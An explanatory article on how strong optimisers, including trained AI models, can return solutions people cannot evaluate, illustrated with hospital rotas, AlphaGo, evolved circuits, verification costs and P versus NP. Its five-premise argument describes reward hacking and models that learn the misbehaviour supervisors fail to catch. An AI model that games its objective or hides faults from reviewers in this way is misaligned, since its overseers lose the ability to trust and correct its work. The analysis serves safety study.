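# Solutions beyond human checking from optimising advanced AI systems

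## Optimisers, objectives and the argument in outline

An optimiser is a process that searches a set of options for one that scores highly on some measure. Route-planning software is an optimiser, and so is the procedure that trains an AI model. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, worry about optimisers becoming much better at searching than people are at judging the results. Such a system might return a plan or a program that scores very well but is bad for the people who asked for it, and they might accept it because they cannot tell that it is bad.

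The argument for this worry depends on a few terms that ordinary speech does not distinguish. An *option* is anything the optimiser could return, and a *solution* is the option it does return, such as a proof, program, design or plan. The *specified objective*, U, is the measure that someone wrote down, trained the system on or used for scoring. Much of the literature calls it a proxy. The *intended goal*, V, is what the people who set the task want, whether or not they can state it. An *evaluator* is whoever or whatever judges a solution, such as a person, a test suite, a proof checker or another AI system.

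If X is the set of options, a perfect optimiser returns the x in X for which U(x) is largest, regardless of V(x).

### A hospital rota

Suppose a hospital's emergency department asks a system for the staff rota that gives the shortest average wait. Each option is a complete rota for one week. U scores each rota by its average wait, with shorter waits scoring higher.

V takes longer to describe. *A General Framework for Physician Rostering Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Meier, Boeckmann and Thielen, 2025) presents rostering software that one cardiology department already uses every day, and its account of a good roster covers much more than speed. Staff need rest between duties, and sometimes a full 24 hours between two night duties. Each duty needs someone with the right qualifications. Night and weekend work should be shared fairly, and individual preferences should count. Rosters that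 break the legal limits on working time can also lead to more medical errors. A manager could add each of these to the request as a rule, as real rostering software allows, but V also includes whatever the manager forgot to add.

*Dynamic Physician Rostering in Emergency Departments* (Dai, Gao and Xie, 2026) reports that emergency-department managers have traditionally focused on average waiting time, so it is a realistic choice of U. But a lower average does not always mean better care. Suppose that under one rota nine patients wait ten minutes and a tenth waits five hours, while under another all ten wait 40 minutes. The first rota scores better, because its average is 39 minutes. Some patients also give up and go home, and the average leaves them out if the hospital counts only patients whom a doctor sees. In one seven-month count that the paper cites, 1,847 patients left without being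 seen, out of 50,766 visits.

*A Component Based Heuristic Search Method with Evolutionary Eliminations* (Li, Aickelin and Burke, 2009) covers weekly schedules for wards of up to 30 nurses at a large UK hospital, where a nurse's contract usually allowed between 50 and 100 different weekly patterns of days and nights. If the emergency department has 30 nurses with the same freedom, the number of possible rotas lies between 50³⁰, which is about 10⁵¹, and 100³⁰, which is 10⁶⁰. Most of these leave some shift short of staff. Even if only one in a trillion trillion met the staffing minimum, the lower figure would still leave about 10²⁷ rotas. A computer that examined a billion of them every second would need some 30 billion years to check them all, more than twice the age of the universe.

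So no one can inspect them all, and no optimiser does either. The procedure that Li and colleagues built starts from a random rota and then repeats a loop:

- It scores each nurse's pattern on how well it suits the nurse and how much it helps to cover the shifts.
- It discards patterns that score below a randomly drawn threshold, along with a few others at random so that the search does not get stuck.
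- It fills the gaps with new patterns and keeps a record of the best complete rota so far.

The resulting rota is good but not guaranteed to be the best. Li and colleagues consider the search for a true optimum infeasible for most real rostering problems, and also "largely meaningless", because administrators want a high-quality schedule quickly. Their U differed from the one in the example. Each pairing of a nurse with a pattern had a score from 0 (perfect) to 100 (unacceptable), set in consultation with the hospital, and the program minimised the total, which did not include patients' waiting times. The same ward with the same 10⁵¹ rotas can therefore have quite different "best" rotas under different measures.

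The optimiser returns one rota, which fits on a page. A manager can read it but may not be able to tell from reading it whether it is good.

### How a current AI model comes to be optimised

Rostering programs of this kind follow steps that a person wrote, whereas the steps a current AI model follows come from an optimisation process. The model begins as a network with a very large number of adjustable connection strengths, called weights. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed it enormous quantities of text and have it predict each next fragment. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The options here are settings of the weights,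 and the specified objective is accurate prediction.

Developers then post-train the model, usually by having it imitate examples of good answers and then applying reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, something scores them, and the algorithm changes the weights so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more probable. Over many rounds, the model's outputs shift towards whatever the scorer rewards. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical handbook on these methods, distinguishes training against a learned judge from training against a program. The learned judge is typically a reward model, a second AI model trained on human comparisons to predict which outputs people prefer. The comparisons come from people such as crowd workers, whom Anthropic engages for "preference selection", according to its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and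 Claude Fable 5. Once a reward model exists, it can score outputs without further human involvement. In the training run that *Rufus-Air* (2026) documents, an openly available reward model supplied every reward, and the only correction was a penalty on overlong answers.

Where a program can decide whether an answer is right, developers often do without the reward model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the reason: every prompt in that model's reinforcement-learning data had an automatic correctness check, so its developers did not have to worry about noise from a reward model overwhelming the training signal. Such checks are rarely available in medicine, law and finance. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks from those three fields, using other AI models as graders. They found that the grader that agreed most closely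 with an expensive reference grader, itself an AI model, did not consistently produce the best-trained model.

Selection continues when people use the finished model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and that have learned through reinforcement learning to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes. A developer can also generate many answers to the same question and keep the one that scores highest, a method called best-of-n, where n is the number of answers. A user who asks for five drafts and sends the most convincing one is doing the same thing, with their own impression as U.

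Optimisation therefore happens twice in the hospital's case. The developer's training process searched over weights for a model that earned high reward. The hospital then has that model search over rotas for a short average wait. The two searches have different specified objectives, chosen by different people.

### Where the worry came from

The worry is much older than these methods. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular assumption that a machine can produce only what people put into it. He cited learning programs for draughts that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed them, using tactics that person had not foreseen.

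Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew two warnings from this. The first was that people might in principle come to understand any machine they could build, but only long after it had finished its task, when criticism was no longer useful. The second was that a machine might pursue the wrong purpose. He imagined a learning machine that controls weapons and trains on war games because it cannot practise in real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differ from the country's aims, the machine may win on points in a way that sacrifices the country's survival. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. He concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it is running had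 better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later developed the concern into a general argument about advanced AI. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, cite all three but complain that most such writing relied on abstract concepts with little connection to modern machine learning. They restate the argument in terms of models that developers pre-train and then tune on human feedback.

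### The argument in five premises

1. *A strong enough optimiser finds solutions that people cannot evaluate.* A manager can read a week's rota for one department. Suppose instead that the system moves staff between ten hospitals hour by hour, on the strength of forecasts that no manager can reproduce. The manager can confirm that someone is on every shift and still have no idea whether the plan is good. Wiener's concern was mostly speed, whereas this premise also covers solutions that stay opaque however long people study them. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, describes the difficulty in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) as a lack of ground truth. When people can read a record of what a system did and judge it directly, they can find faults and fix them. They cannot reliably do so when the work is too complex to follow and its problems are too subtle to catch.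 He did not think that the models of November 2025 had reached that point.

2. *Being capable does not settle what a system pursues.* A system that can plan rotas for ten hospitals may well contain the information that exhausted nurses make more mistakes. It does not follow that it will look for rotas that let nurses sleep. The general form of this claim is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

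3. *The specified objective differs from the intended goal.* The hospital wrote down average waiting time and wants good care. For reinforcement learning, Ngo and colleagues call a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards fail to correspond to what its designer actually prefers, which makes misspecification a matter of degree. When a system scores well on U in a way that defeats V, researchers speak of reward hacking.

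4. *More optimisation pressure exploits the difference.* Optimisation pressure is how strongly a search selects options for their score, measured by how rare the chosen option would be without the selection. Picking the best of ten random rotas applies a little pressure, and picking the best of a trillion applies a great deal. According to this premise, the harder the search, the more likely it is that the winning rota owes its score to something that shortens the recorded average and does patients no good. The familiar version is Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people make it a target.

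5. *Selecting by human judgement favours errors that people miss.* A manager who sends back every rota with a visible fault will end up with rotas that are sound and rotas whose faults the manager did not notice. When human approval also trains the model, the same filter operates in every round. Ngo and colleagues point out that penalising the misbehaviour supervisors catch can leave a model with the kinds they do not catch.

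*Conclusion: people may accept bad solutions without being able to tell.*

The conclusion needs several of these claims to hold of the same solution. If short waits were all that anyone wanted, an unreadable rota would do no harm. If U and V differed but the staff could see at a glance that a rota was dangerous, they would send it back. The trouble comes when a rota scores well on U but badly on V and no one can see that it does. The claim about pressure gives a reason to expect a hard search to find such rotas more often than chance would.

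The two remaining claims rule out the obvious remedies. Letting people veto whatever looks wrong to them fails if the worst errors are the ones that look right. Nor can the hospital rely on a sufficiently intelligent system to do what it meant, because the system might understand that perfectly well and still search for the shortest average wait.

The word "may" in the conclusion matters because the five premises don't establish how often such failures occur. The premises also don't require a system that means harm or sets out to deceive anyone. The search procedure of Li and colleagues has no intentions, and if the hospital had supplied the wrong preference costs, the procedure would still have improved the rota as measured by those costs.

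## What it means for a solution to be beyond human checking

The argument assumes that a strong enough optimiser finds solutions people cannot evaluate. "Cannot evaluate" can mean four things, and each can be true when the other three are false.

- *People could not have predicted the solution.* A program suggests that two nurses swap shifts, which closes a gap in the rota that the manager had spent an hour on. The manager had not thought of the swap, but sees at once why it works, that it closes the gap and that it harms nobody.
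- *People do not understand why it works.* For decades doctors prescribed aspirin for pain without knowing how it acted on the body. Any of them would have suggested it unaided, patients could confirm that the pain eased, and nobody doubted that this was good.
- *People cannot confirm that it meets the stated criterion.* The hospital asks for the rota with the shortest average wait of all possible rotas, and the program returns the one already in use. The manager half expected that, understands why the rota keeps waits short, and knows from a year's experience that it treats patients and staff well. But there are at least 10⁵¹ alternatives, and the manager cannot go through them to confirm that none is faster.
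- *People cannot judge whether meeting the criterion is good.* The program moves a doctor from the wards to the emergency department. The manager would have guessed as much, knows why it shortens the wait, and can confirm the result with a clock. Whether the hospital's patients are better off overall depends on what the ward patients lost, which nobody has measured.

To confirm a solution is to check how well it scores on the specified objective, U, whereas to judge it is to assess how well it serves the intended goal, V. A solution isn't harmful just because it is surprising or obscure. Judgement matters most to the argument's conclusion, because the solutions it warns about do score well on U. For example, a hospital could confirm a rota's score perfectly and still accept a bad rota.

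### Expecting a win without predicting the moves

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent (a system that chooses actions) cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds and cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice, who cannot imagine everything it might play. But the novice can be sure that the program will not physically knock over the board, so it is easy to contain in the wider world.

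An agent is usually uncontainable because it is better than its observers at the task. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Programmers who want a program to play superhuman chess therefore have to give up predicting its moves unaided. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. When he proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, his editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

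People can still predict how the game will end. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes an observer who becomes less sure of a program's moves but more sure of their outcome. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives the everyday example of a passenger whose friend is driving to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict the turns but can predict that the car will reach the airport.

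A thought experiment shows that beliefs about a chess player's next move are separate from beliefs about whether it will win. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer assigns a probability to every legal move. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about each player's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

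An observer should also interpret surprising moves by Deep Blue and RandomBlue differently. Deep Blue plays a move x only if it has calculated that x offers a better chance of winning than every other move y, or EU[x] > EU[y]. If it plays a move the observer thought unlikely, the observer should conclude that the move is stronger than it looked. If RandomBlue plays the same move, the observer should conclude that it picked a bad move at random.

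This reasoning gives people grounds to trust a system they cannot follow, but only to achieve its objective. In chess, the program's objective is to win, which is also what its owner wants. In the hospital, the same reasoning supports a confident forecast that the average wait will fall, but no forecast about care. A surprising rota probably does score better than the manager would have guessed, but the manager cannot tell from the surprise whether the rota treats patients faster or merely drives the slow cases away.

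### Rich and narrow domains

None of this applies to noughts and crosses. A perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy, because people can play that game perfectly too. How far a clever system can outrun its observers therefore depends on the domain, and the Arbital entry *rich domain* proposes two tests, both relative to human intelligence. A domain is richer the more fully it meets them:

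1. There are so many options, with so little pattern among them, that people cannot find all the best strategies.
2. What people know of its mechanics does not let them easily rule out particular events, or rule out that some goal is achievable.

The entry arranges examples from narrow to rich: noughts and crosses as pure logic, chess as pure logic, Go as pure logic, noughts and crosses in the real world, the human brain, the internet, the real world. Real-world noughts and crosses ranks above Go, even though Go has vastly more positions, because Go's rules allow only placing stones, while a physical game takes place among people and machines. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists some of a player's options in a real chess match, such as annoying the opponent, bribing the referees or switching pieces while nobody is looking.

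A rota has broad effects on exhaustion, resignations and missed diagnoses, even though it seems narrow by the second test because it only assigns people to shifts. An evaluator who treats it as a table of names and hours can check every entry and still miss most of what matters.

Yudkowsky notes that an agent less competent than people overall may still surprise them by searching a region of possible solutions that they find hard to handle. He reserves the term *strong* uncontainability for an agent that uses facts people lack, so that they would not recognise its strategy as good even if they saw it beforehand. His example is an 11th-century household that wants to cool its rooms. Its members could see the merit of running river water over nearby surfaces, but they could not tell from a sketch of an air conditioner that it would work, because they do not know the facts it relies on.

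But if someone built the air conditioner and switched it on, they would feel the cold air. Under strong uncontainability, people can't recognise the solution in advance, but they can often confirm it by trying it. How reassuring this is depends on how quickly the result appears and how much harm a failed trial would do.

### A Go move, an evolved circuit and a forty-year plan

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. Its 37th move in the second game became famous. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had already beaten 5–0, explains on Google Arts & Culture that this was the program's estimate of the chance that a human player would choose it. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators at first thought the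 move was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

Prediction failed, but the other difficulties turned out to be mild. The result of the game confirmed that AlphaGo's moves as a whole met the criterion, though only later study could credit a single move. No one had to ask whether winning was good. How well people understood the move depended on the observer. Fan Hui was puzzled too, but within about ten seconds he saw how it fitted the stones already on the board. Humans can also produce this kind of surprise. In the fourth game Lee played an equally improbable move and won.

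Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, describes a solution that worked although its mechanism was obscure. Thompson, at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. He used a chip whose cells software can rewire, restricted the search to 100 cells, and supplied no clock by which the circuit could time the tones. The search was a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection:

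- It began with 50 random wirings, each a string of 1,800 bits.
- It loaded each wiring onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones, and scored the wiring on the gap between its average output voltages for the two.
- It kept the best wiring, bred 49 more from the higher scorers with random mutations, and repeated the cycle for 5,000 generations, over two to three weeks.

The winner separated the tones perfectly, as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope. Only 32 of the 100 cells contributed. Some of those had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them at a constant value. He suspected that they acted through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects on their neighbours. Engineers who later probed the circuit found that it goes inactive during each input pulse but responds correctly to the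 pulse's length after it ends, and they never fully established how it does this.

Thompson could confirm the score without understanding the circuit, but the circuit could fail in conditions that the score did not cover. It worked throughout the 10-degree range of temperatures in which it had evolved. When he warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker. The best wiring also scored about 7% lower on a different part of the same chip. These faults were easy to find once he thought to look for them, and a designer who understood the mechanism would have known where to look. People who don't understand a solution may be unable to judge how it will behave outside the conditions they thought to test.

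The engineers also did not need a full explanation to answer their most important question, which was whether the chip would slowly drift into bad behaviour. They showed that it returns to a fixed, stable state during every pulse, which makes such drift very unlikely.

Suppose that a health ministry asks for a plan to train doctors that will minimise waiting times over the next 40 years. The ministry may be able to read every page and recognise every step. Like the Go players, it could check whether the plan met the criterion simply by waiting for the result, but the result would come 40 years too late to inform the decision. Wiener's warning about criticism that comes after a machine has finished its task applies here too, even though people carry out the plan themselves.

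Whether a plan can be reversed is a separate question from how soon its effects appear. If the plan closes a medical school, the effects may show within five years, but by then the teachers will have left. A plan with slow effects that people can revise every year is safer than one with quick effects that they cannot undo. When effects are both slow and irreversible, an evaluator has to rely on forecasts, which are hard to make for an unpredictable or poorly understood solution.

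### Impossible, too costly or too much to read

Let c be the least money or time an evaluator would need to settle some question about a solution, and B the most this evaluator can spend. A check is impossible in principle if no finite c would be enough for anyone. It is too demanding if c is finite but larger than B. There is too much to read if each check needs less than B but the checks that arrive together need more than B in total.

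Physics makes some checks impossible. In a pinball machine, according to the research group AI Impacts, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce off a disc, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disc. No one can measure the ball's position more finely than the width of an atom, so no amount of money would make it possible to forecast the next bounce reliably. Anyone can still check a forecast afterwards by watching the ball, so only checking in advance is impossible. Other limits come from the theory of computation, which sorts problems into complexity classes by how fast the work grows with the size of the problem.

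Most of the 2026 literature is about cost. *VEX-Bench* (2026) compared the cost of generating misinformation articles with the cost of having an AI agent fact-check them. An article from the model Sonnet 4.5 cost 1.38 US cents to write and 17.89 cents to check, about 13 times as much, and most of the checking cost went on web searches. For the cheapest models, which wrote an article for about a tenth of a cent, checking cost more than 100 times as much as writing. Eighteen cents is affordable for one article, but at Sonnet 4.5's prices a million articles would cost about $14,000 to write and $179,000 to check.

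*NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery with AI, considers the case where someone has to check every candidate. If generating a candidate costs g and checking it costs τ on average, a budget M covers M/(g + τ) candidates. With the Sonnet prices, $100 pays for about 519 checked articles. Making the writing free would raise that only to 559, whereas halving the cost of checking would raise it to 968. The cost of checking can also grow faster than a candidate's length ℓ. *NOVA* models it as τ₀ℓ^β, with β at least 1. If β were 2, a plan twice as long would cost four times as much to check.

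*VEX-Bench* counts one check per article, but in science many people check the same work. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author does the work of setting out an argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it must reconstruct the reasoning. The effort of checking also depends on what the author supplies. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. They found that 83% had published code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Results from systems without these are hard to check for an ordinary reason that their developers could fix.

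Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, bring delay into the calculation. In their economic model, the cost of verifying a task is

c = w(S) × t / S,

where t is the time before the truth about the outcome emerges, S is the checker's accumulated experience and w(S) is the price of that person's time. The delay is milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches, and years for a venture-capital investment. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can foresee some results without waiting for them. But if an expert with twice the experience charges more than twice as much, checking becomes dearer. The formula captures the ministry's 40 years quite well. It has no term for whether a mistake can be undone, so it would assign the same cost to a plan that people can revise and one that they cannot.

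AI can produce more work than people have time to read before it produces work too difficult for them to understand, according to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reported that, as of August 2026, its Claude models led 26% of its research and development work. "Leading" means that the model completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the output, but the definition doesn't require the person to understand it. An engineer might be able to understand any one of these changes in an afternoon but not have time to understand them all. In major open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found more code and fewer human review comments per line.

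Under one proposal, independent auditors would test whether anyone understands the work. They would pick a piece of research, such as a new training recipe, and question the people responsible in a meeting much like a thesis defence. Contributors could use AI to find and display their work, but not to generate answers. For each important aspect of the design, the software's behaviour and the process that led to it, at least one contributor must have a deep understanding. For the findings and their analysis, good familiarity is enough. No one has to explain why the AI model itself behaves as it does, beyond what the industry generally understands. The auditors would look for understanding that existed when the team approved the work, and give little credit for cramming. If the team fails, the company must hold back every release that depends on the work until the team has filled the gap in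 its understanding.

Auditing a random sample takes less work than checking every contribution. If a fraction f of all contributions would fail, then n random audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 99% chance of finding one takes 17 audits if a quarter of contributions would fail, and 90 if only 5% would. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, and it applies to detecting a general decline, so the sample could easily miss a single dangerous change.

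The audits remain a proposal, and they would measure understanding. A team can explain a design fluently and still be wrong about whether it works or whether it is wise. The reason to audit understanding, as Thompson's circuit suggests, is that people who know how something works have a better idea of where it might fail.

### The post-comprehension regime

The people who build tests for AI models face a version of the same problem. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, define the *post-comprehension regime* as the situation in which current kinds of benchmark, or standard test, cannot measure any significant improvement in the most advanced language models. In this regime at least one of four conditions holds:

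- A1: people cannot reliably write questions hard enough for the best models.
- A2: no trusted answers exist, because people cannot in practice verify even a reference answer that a model proposes.
- A3: people cannot feasibly evaluate an answer as a whole.
- A4: labels of difficulty lose their meaning, because people cannot tell a hard question from an ambiguous or badly posed one.

A2 and A3 are failures to confirm an answer. A1 and A4 concern the examiner's ability to write test questions, which can break down while the answers remain easy to check. Any one of the four is enough, so a field can enter the regime even if people can check every answer it has produced. None of the four concerns whether a correct answer would be good for anyone, so the definition excludes the failure of judgement.

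Marro and colleagues support their diagnosis mainly by showing how quickly models reach high scores on new tests. Models took about three years to pass 90% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but one scored 93.3% on the problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, as soon as they appeared. This is good evidence that it is getting harder to write questions that models find hard, but weak evidence that people cannot check the answers, since each AIME answer is a whole number that a marker can compare with a key. Long research proofs would be better evidence for A2 and A3, because confirming 50 pages may be infeasible even when a reader could still settle whether one particular step is wrong. The protocol Marro and colleagues propose uses this difference by having AI critics look for specific errors and people rule on them.

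### Uncheckable for whom

One reply is that the limits of human checking change over time. Any competent engineer today can assess the sketch that would have baffled people in the 11th century. Go players have had ten years to study move 37. An AI agent can now fact-check an article for 18 cents, and a company that cannot read all its code could hire auditors to sample it. Software can check formal proofs too long for a person to read. On this view, a solution is uncheckable only given the present tools, time and institutions, all of which people can improve.

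"Uncheckable" means little until someone specifies who is checking, what question they are trying to settle, and what resources they have before they must decide. Marro and colleagues define a correct answer as one that survives a particular set of critics, given a particular verifier and resource budget, so a stronger critic might later find an error in it. They also caution that people who rely on a tool must still understand how it behaves and make sure they have asked it the right question. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone has to make sure that the statement is the one they meant.

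But the premise needs only solutions that the people in charge cannot check before they act on them, even if they could be checked later. To prevent this, the boundary of what people can check would have to move at least as fast as the systems improve, and Catalini and colleagues argue that it will not. They subtract the share of tasks that people can affordably verify from the share that AI can affordably perform, and expect the difference to widen because computing power keeps getting cheaper while human time and experience remain scarce. Much of that conclusion comes from how they divide the work. Once a test can do the checking, they count it as part of the automated task, so human verifiers are by definition left with the part that no test covers. How large that part is, and whether it is growing, has to be measured.

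Whether people can check a given solution depends on who is checking, what tools they have and how much time they get. One manager with a free afternoon could not check a plan from the system that moves staff between ten hospitals. A team of analysts with a simulator and a month might be able to predict fairly well how the plan would affect patients. If the system issues a new plan every hour, the team can study its method and audit a sample of past plans, but it can't spend a month checking each plan before it takes effect.

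## Whether checking is easier than finding

Many people who expect AI systems to find solutions they could not find themselves still hope to check those solutions. For example, someone may be able to follow a proof they could never have composed. If checking were always easy for the people who have to do it, a strong optimiser would never leave them with a solution they could not evaluate. Computer science has a precise version of this idea, but it covers fewer problems than people often assume.

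### Factoring, P and NP

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The difference grows quickly with the length of the number. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, a post on the mathematician John D. Cook's blog, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Schoolbook multiplication needs about a million single-digit steps, which a computer completes in a fraction of a second. Trying divisors one at a time could take around 10⁹⁹⁹ steps. Faster methods exist, but finding the primes is still practically impossible, and much of the internet's security depends on this.

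Complexity theorists describe the contrast with two classes of yes-or-no problem:

- A problem is in *P* if some program can solve every case of it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³ for an input of n digits.
- A problem is in *NP* if every case whose answer is yes has a *certificate*, a piece of extra information that lets a program confirm the yes within the same kind of limit.

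Factoring becomes a yes-or-no problem when phrased as whether a number N has a divisor between 2 and k. The divisor is the certificate, and long division confirms it. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a program that can solve a problem quickly can confirm a yes without a certificate. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, meaning that every problem whose yes answers are quick to confirm is also quick to solve. Most experts believe that the classes differ. Even if they do, factoring might be easy, since nobody has proved that it lacks a fast method.

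On 3 December 2026, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics, now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). The nearest result so far came ten days earlier, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about calculations built from additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes VP ≠ VNP as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, but proving it leaves P versus NP open.

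Fortnow illustrates the question with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone given such a list can check it by looking up 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows a significantly faster way to find such a list than trying every group of 300.

The definition of NP requires a short, checkable certificate only when the answer is yes. If an employee reports that Facebook contains no group of 300 mutual friends, the manager has no list to check and may wonder whether the employee looked hard enough. Some problems also have certificates for a no answer. To show that N has no divisor between 2 and k, someone can supply all of N's prime factors, with a certificate that each is prime. Nobody knows of a comparably short certificate for the absence of such a group of friends.

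Calling a rota the best possible also involves a "no", because it means that no other rota is better. Sometimes a simple bound is enough to confirm this. If a department must fill 90 shifts a week and no nurse may work more than five, every rota needs at least 18 nurses. The manager can therefore confirm that a rota with 18 nurses is the smallest possible without looking at any of the 10⁵¹ alternatives. Cook's post notes that for some kinds of optimisation, such as linear programming, the method that finds the best solution also produces a certificate that it is the best. A powerful computer might find the solution and a phone might verify it. But rotas must use whole nurses and whole shifts, and no general method guarantees a short certificate for problems of this kind.

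### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 an AI system helped to find a solution that was hard to discover and quick to check. It was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomial maps. These maps turn one point into another by adding and multiplying its coordinates. According to the conjecture, if a polynomial map never sends two sufficiently close points to the same spot, it never sends any two points to the same spot, however far apart they are. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the conjecture was false, having found the counterexample with the company's model Fable 5, as Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* (2026) recounts.

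The map takes a point (z₁, z₂, z₃) to a point with these coordinates:

- (1 + z₁z₂)³z₃ + z₂²(1 + z₁z₂)(4 + 3z₁z₂)
- z₂ + 3z₁(1 + z₁z₂)²z₃ + 3z₁z₂²(4 + 3z₁z₂)
- 2z₁ − 3z₁²z₂ − z₁³z₃

A checker has two facts to confirm. The first is that the map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches space around a point, is never zero. A routine calculation shows that it is −2 everywhere. The second is that the map sends at least two different points to the same point. It sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). For example, the last coordinate of the result is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 for the second point and −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 for the third.

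The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls this "an extremely quick verification" but considers it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the map. The map consists of three polynomials in three variables, each of degree at most seven, so each has only 120 coefficients to adjust at most. The determinant could have had degree 18, with 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, all of which must be zero. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a computer-checked verification dated the day of the announcement.

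As with Thompson's circuit, people could confirm that the solution worked before they understood why. Tao rebuilt the map from the multiplication of simpler polynomials to make it look less like a miracle, but he still had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one step. Unlike the circuit, the solution cannot fail when the temperature changes, because the calculation covers every case the claim is about.

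The check was short because Alpöge was claiming that a counterexample exists. A proof of the conjecture would have had to cover every polynomial map, so checking three points would not have been enough. Tao describes the two-dimensional version as still open, and a search that found no counterexample there would not prove that version true.

### Wentworth's objection and Christiano's replies

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks that people draw the wrong lesson from such cases. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he points out that NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The belief that P ≠ NP therefore supports the claim that checking is easier than finding where checking is easy, but it gives no reason to think that checking is easy for other problems.

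Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, or eventually stops running. This is easy, since the program can just print "hello" and end, but checking whether someone else's program halts can be very hard. For example, a short program can search for positive whole numbers that satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n greater than 2, and stop if it finds any. Whether this search would ever stop was an open question from 1637 until Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s.

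No general method for checking can exist, as Alan Turing showed in 1936. Suppose someone had a program H that could take the text of any program, together with an input, and always report correctly whether that program halts on that input. A programmer could then write a program D that does the following:

1. It takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text.
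2. If H reports that p halts, D runs forever.
3. If H reports that p runs forever, D stops.

When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H reports that it halts, and halts if H reports that it runs forever. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist. Computer scientists call the halting problem *undecidable*.

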